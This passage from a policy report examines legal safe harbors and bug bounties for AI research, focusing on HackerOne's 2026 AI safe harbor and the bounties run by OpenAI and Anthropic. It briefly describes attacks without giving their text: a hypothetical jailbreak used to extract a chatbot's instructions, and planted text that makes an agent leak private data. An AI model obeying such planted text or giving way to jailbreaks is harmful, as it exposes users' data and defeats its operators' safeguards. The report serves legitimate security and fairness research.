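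In June 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and Kevin Klyman also made their case to the federal government, in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists. They complained that companies still did not allow researchers to test whether a chatbot could be jailbroken in ways that threatened national security. HackerOne turned to companies in January 2026, when it published its contractual safe harbor for AI research.

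The largest developers still kept close control over outside testing. Johnson reported that OpenAI chose the members of its red-teaming network from applicants and decided what they worked on, and that some worked as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI ran a separate access program for research on safety and misuse. Anthropic's disclosure policy defined good-faith research as testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. A bias researcher would have trouble meeting that definition or the Justice Department's.

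### A common system for reporting flaws

The two campaigns came together in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It grew out of a workshop led by Stanford, MIT and Princeton, the universities of Klyman, Longpre and Kapoor. Cohen and Dane Sherrets, an innovations architect at HackerOne, are among its co-authors and summarized it for the company in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*.

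The paper is about general-purpose AI, meaning models that other companies build into many different products. Its proposals are based partly on software security practices. Testers who filled in a standardized flaw report and followed published rules of engagement would have a safe harbor. A central disclosure hub would collect the reports and share them across organizations.

The reason for a hub is that a flaw in one AI system may also exist in others. For example, a tester might find that a shop's chatbot gives worse advice to customers with foreign names because of a model the shop has licensed. A report to the shop alone would not reach the model's developer or the other businesses that use the model. Cohen had raised a similar problem at the copyright hearing.

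Cohen and Sherrets also raised a problem that Cohen's letter to the Justice Department had left out. Terms of service often ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection," and a company can forbid most serious testing by reading those phrases broadly. This brought Cohen closer to the academics, who had started with terms of service.

HackerOne has a clear interest in the plan, since it already runs disclosure programs and supported a flaw bounty for Anthropic. But the academics, who had no bounty business to promote, had reached much the same view of safe harbors a year earlier.

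### Impostors and dangerous methods

Some worry that criminals will claim the protection of any safe harbor. When the Justice Department published its 2022 policy, the law firm Foley & Lardner warned in *New DOJ CFAA Enforcement Policy Offers Solace* that the policy might encourage attackers to pose as genuine researchers.

Under a charging policy, a thief gains little by calling himself a researcher, because prosecutors decline a case only if the evidence shows good-faith research. Cohen's exclusions for extortion and large-scale copying of data would give prosecutors clear signs of bad faith to look for. The policy also leaves a company free to suspend anyone it suspects.

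Protection from suspension is riskier because it weakens one of the controls that companies use to stop misuse. Someone who persuades a model to explain how to make a weapon keeps the instructions even if he is later shown to have acted in bad faith. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that universities or nonprofits vet people first. Vetting would probably keep out most impostors, but it would also favor academics over unaffiliated hackers. Both groups could use an appeal process, but only after their access had been interrupted.

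The other worry is that published research will teach people how to cause harm. Software security usually handles this through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing. Cohen's 2024 letter and the 2025 paper recommend the same for AI. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers without guidance sometimes shared too much as well as too little, so clear rules might even reduce careless publication.

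Coordinated disclosure works less well when the same trick defeats several companies' models, since one company may fix the flaw long before the others. A hub could warn them all, but it would also collect reports of unfixed flaws in one place. Geiger had objected to the draft Cyber Resilience Act for much the same reason. Cohen and Sherrets do not explain who would have access to the hub or how it would protect the reports.

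A safe harbor that brings in many more reports of AI flaws would also require developers to have people ready to handle them. By July 2026, according to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Some maintainers of such software asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they needed time to write fixes.

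### Research that uses AI

Glasswing uses an AI model to look for flaws in ordinary software, whereas Cohen's proposals mainly concern testing AI models themselves. The difference matters for state legislation. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), disclose.io reviewed ten bills in seven states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten contained a safe harbor for authorized, good-faith security research that uses an advanced model.

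The bills require large AI developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, but do not make researchers liable for anything. A Michigan bill, for example, covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model." The bills' thresholds are far above the harm any authorized security test would cause. Michigan's is more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

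*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* raises a concern about how developers will comply. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse any request that resembles hacking, even from someone whose client has approved the work. The review presents this as an inference and notes that AI companies refused such requests before anyone drafted the bills. The inference is plausible, but the bills' effect would be hard to measure.

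Connecticut's law comes closest to distinguishing testers from attackers. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorization, or beyond the authorization given, that damages data or a system. Authorized tests therefore fall outside the risk that developers must plan for. But unlike a safe harbor, the law does not forbid developers to treat such tests as misuse.

Cohen's charging policy would not solve this problem. A security consultant who uses a chatbot to examine a client's network already has the client's permission, but she needs the chatbot's developer to provide a model that will do the work.

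## HackerOne's contractual safe harbor for AI research, 2026

By the start of 2026, no government body had given AI researchers a safe harbor, but companies could still offer one for their own systems. On January 20, HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can make to people who test their AI.

Cohen told Johnson her reason was that the law was not keeping up with AI. HackerOne's launch announcement (2026) also quoted her as saying that "AI testing breaks down when expectations are unclear," because companies want tests but researchers fear the consequences of doing them. A contract works well when the company wants its systems tested, but does much less when it doesn't.

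### What counts as good-faith AI research

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines good-faith AI research as accessing or using an AI system to test, evaluate, investigate or correct "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome." The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of the system or its users.

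The Gold Standard Safe Harbor covers only work done "solely" on a "security flaw or vulnerability." The AI version drops "solely" and "security" and adds "unintended outcome." If a chatbot gives worse answers to customers with foreign names, the company presumably did not intend this, so the new definition lets researchers study it. The same reasoning applies to invented facts and abusive language. Dropping "solely" also helps academics, who may want to compare several models as well as find faults in one.

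The new phrase is weak because an outsider cannot know what a company intended. Suppose an insurer deliberately has its chatbot steer people from poor districts toward expensive policies. A tester who exposed this would have to call it a "flaw," and the insurer would probably disagree.

The requirement about using the results could also cause trouble for research on bias, because it still refers to "security or safety" and mentions the people who *use* the system. A bank's loan-scoring model can harm applicants who never use it, and a researcher trying to help them would have to argue that fairness is part of safety. *AI Bug Bounty*, HackerOne's customer guide, supports that argument by listing biased output as an AI safety issue. But the safe harbor itself mentions neither bias nor "trustworthiness," the term in the Hacking Policy Council's copyright draft.

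### What an adopter promises

A company that adopts HackerOne's safe harbor text declares that good-faith AI research is authorized and makes three promises. The promises apply to research on AI systems the company owns or controls, if the researcher reports the work while the company's program is active.

- The company exempts the research from any terms of service or acceptable-use rules that would interfere with it, "on a limited basis." HackerOne does not define the limit.
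- It will not sue the researcher or report her to the authorities, even for bypassing technical measures that protect an AI system in the program's scope.
- If somebody else takes legal action against her, the company will take steps to make known that she acted in good faith. She has to ask for this, and the company has to have the information. It does not promise to pay for her defense.

The reporting condition makes it unclear whether some honest researchers are protected. Someone who tests a chatbot for a week and finds no flaw has nothing to report, but would be wise to send the company a note anyway. The text does not protect researchers who publish without telling the company.

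HackerOne also gives examples of conduct that "may be inconsistent" with good faith: withholding findings until someone pays; doing unnecessary damage or taking sensitive data; and reverse engineering, training on or duplicating a system to create a competing product. The last example is narrower than the general bans on reverse engineering that Cohen and Sherrets had criticized, because it seems to apply only to researchers building a competing product.

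A company that adopts the safe harbor does not promise to keep anyone's account open. The exemption removes one common reason for suspension, but the company could still close an account because its automated filters flagged the prompts. The threat of a ban was the main complaint in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a memo that HackerOne lists among the recommendations its text follows.

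### A chatbot that discriminates

Suppose the shop's customer-service chatbot can also grant refunds. A tester opens accounts under English and Arabic names, sends the same complaint from each, and finds that the accounts with English names get refunds more often. She then uses a jailbreak prompt to extract the chatbot's instructions, hoping to learn why. She reports all of this to the shop, which has adopted HackerOne's text and put the chatbot in scope.

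| Legal risk | What protects her | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The shop sues over the invented accounts, which break its terms | The exemption from terms of service | The undefined "limited basis"; the shop can still close the accounts |
| The shop sues or reports her under the CFAA | The declaration that her research is authorized, and the promise not to sue or report | Prosecutors can act on their own, though her authorization weakens their case |
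| The shop sues under Section 1201 over the jailbreak | The promise not to sue for bypassing technical measures | Little, since the Register of Copyrights does not think a jailbreak prompt violates Section 1201 by itself |
| Another company sues her | The shop's promise to make her good faith known | The other company can still sue |

If the shop has not adopted HackerOne's AI research safe harbor, the researcher has none of the protections in the middle column. The Gold Standard would be a poor substitute because she was testing for discrimination.

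Suppose the shop has adopted HackerOne's text, but the fault lies in a language model it licenses from another firm. The shop can authorize tests of its own chatbot but, as the text makes clear, not research on someone else's AI system. The researcher's prompts reached both. The developer might have no good claim against her, especially if she never accepted its terms, but the shop cannot rule one out. To confirm the cause, she would want to test the model directly, which requires the developer's permission, so the developer would have to adopt the text too.

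If she instead tells the shop that she has found something embarrassing and will explain once it pays her, her behavior matches the first item on HackerOne's list of bad examples. The promises also do not apply yet, because she hasn't reported her research. The shop could sue her, report her or both. She would avoid this if she reported everything and then claimed a bounty the shop had advertised.

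### Who has adopted it

HackerOne's customers have to opt in to the AI safe harbor, which, unlike the Gold Standard, is not on by default. Those who do get a badge on their program page, and only HackerOne's staff can then turn the safe harbor off. This should discourage a company from dropping it in a moment of irritation with a researcher.

HackerOne also promotes the safe harbor as useful to the lawyers of companies that adopt it. Some privacy laws require companies to report data breaches and distinguish authorized from unauthorized access. If a tester comes across personal data, a clear statement that the company had authorized her may help it show that no reportable breach occurred.

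HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the AI safe harbor, although it had named some when it introduced the Gold Standard. It does not appear to have published a list or a count since. The nearest available figure is for the Gold Standard. *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a survey by pwnkit, which makes an automated hacking tool, reports that 171 of the 590 programs visible from a researcher's account, or 29 percent, had adopted it. The figure is rough, because pwnkit keeps its data private and its page describes a rule change dated five days after the page itself. But if fewer than a third of programs had adopted the Gold Standard after three and a half years, the optional AI safe harbor has probably not spread far in its first year.

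### The case for AI bug bounties

A safe harbor makes testing less risky, but it does not give researchers a place to send reports or a reason to write them. Cohen and HackerOne therefore want companies to extend their disclosure programs and bounties to AI problems, including those that are not security flaws.

The best evidence for this comes from outside the company. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36 percent had no disclosure channel and only 18 percent addressed AI security. Where vendors took a position on AI flaws, 90 percent accepted reports of model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it, but only 45 percent accepted reports of harmful output, 27 percent jailbreaks and 17 percent hallucinations. Yet when Piao and colleagues compared the policies with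 a public database of AI incidents, most of the incidents concerned content safety, the kind of problem vendors were less willing to accept reports about.

HackerOne's AI business is growing, by the company's own figures. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, told Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, that the number of programs with AI in scope had doubled in two years and that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities had risen by 222 percent. Neither figure measures how many of those programs accept reports of bias.

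Morgan Reed objected at the copyright hearing that bias is harder to judge than a break-in. OpenAI took a similar position in 2023, when it excluded model safety issues from its bug bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs," TechTarget reported.

HackerOne advises customers to decide beforehand which safety problems count by setting "flags," each with a fixed payment. For example, a company might pay $250 for any prompt that makes an image generator produce a picture containing blood. By comparison, HackerOne's suggested minimum for a critical report is $5,000 on an AI system with some existing safeguards, or $10,000 on one that testers have already examined thoroughly.

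Flags could work for some kinds of discrimination. The shop could pay anyone who shows that, over several hundred identical complaints, its chatbot grants refunds to one group of names noticeably more often than to another. A condescending tone would be harder to define. Oddly, though, the same guide gives "bias without security impact" as an example of what a company might put out of scope. A customer who followed that suggestion would exclude the reports that Cohen has spent years saying companies need.

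### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

OpenAI has since changed its position. On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Much of it concerns agents, AI systems that act for a user. A researcher could report that text planted by an attacker makes someone's ChatGPT agent leak private data, provided the attack works at least half the time. Such a threshold is a sensible way for a company to judge erratic behavior, and a bias bounty could set a similar one.

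The program does not cover jailbreaks, and its list of eligible problems omits bias. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps." A report of discrimination might show direct harm but lack such steps, because a developer often cannot trace bias to one thing it can fix.

Anthropic's public bounty on HackerOne is narrower. Under the terms of May 7, 2026, Anthropic pays for flaws in its code and infrastructure. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope, and Anthropic asks people to report them by email. It later opened a separate HackerOne program, announced when it redeployed its Claude Fable 5 model, for jailbreaks that get past that model's cybersecurity safeguards.

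Both companies have offered their larger jailbreak rewards to smaller groups. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* of 2025 offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Participants had to apply or be invited. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many topics, and started with researchers from an earlier program. Restricting who can take part is easier to defend for these programs than for bias testing, because a successful entry could help someone make a weapon.

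Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets testers publish whenever they like. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to disclose what they find, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation and sets no deadline for giving it. Researchers may still report similar flaws to other companies. OpenAI's biology bounty put all prompts, answers and findings under a nondisclosure agreement. This report has only a second-hand account of the rule for OpenAI's ordinary security bounty. According to BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, researchers must keep their findings confidential until OpenAI authorizes disclosure, typically within 90 days. OpenAI did not mention publication when it announced its safety bounty. HackerOne's AI safe harbor gives researchers no right to publish either.

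Anthropic's legal promises also differ from HackerOne's. Anthropic will not sue people who make a good-faith effort to follow its policy, but it decides who has done so "in our sole determination," which HackerOne's guidance advises against. Anthropic also expects researchers to comply with all applicable laws, which does little to reassure someone who wants protection because she cannot tell whether her test is lawful.

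The May 7 record of Anthropic's bounty shows neither of HackerOne's safe harbors. That same day, Anthropic closed an older disclosure program that did have the Gold Standard safe harbor. OpenAI's safety bounty runs on Bugcrowd, according to SecurityWeek, so HackerOne cannot offer OpenAI the AI safe harbor text as a setting on its own platform.

### Too many reports

Bounty programs have meanwhile had trouble with AI-generated reports, which staff must check even though they can convincingly describe flaws that do not exist. According to pwnkit, the open-source project curl announced that it would end its bounty because of such reports. In July 2026, GitHub split its program into a public and a private one after a flood of them (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

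HackerOne responded in May 2026 with penalties for misusing AI. According to pwnkit, a first offense brings a final warning, a second a 12-month suspension and a third a permanent ban. Misuse includes inventing evidence, submitting poor reports in bulk and generating excessive traffic. Organizations that run automated tools against the platform must identify themselves and follow stricter rules.

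HackerOne continues to pay outside researchers. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, argued that people who hunt with the same AI models will share the same blind spots. She told Zorz that it would become harder to earn money from routine findings, but that payouts to researchers had risen 26 percent in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. Her company depends on those researchers, but the payouts are some evidence that customers still find their work worth paying for.

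Bounty programs' bans on automated tools could unintentionally restrict bias research. One strange answer is weak evidence of discrimination, so a careful tester may need to send hundreds or thousands of nearly identical prompts, probably with a script. HackerOne's AI safe harbor exempts testers from a company's terms of service and acceptable-use rules, but it does not clearly exempt them from a bounty program's own ban on automated tools. pwnkit found such bans in 131 of the 590 programs it examined, while only two programs expressly allowed automation.
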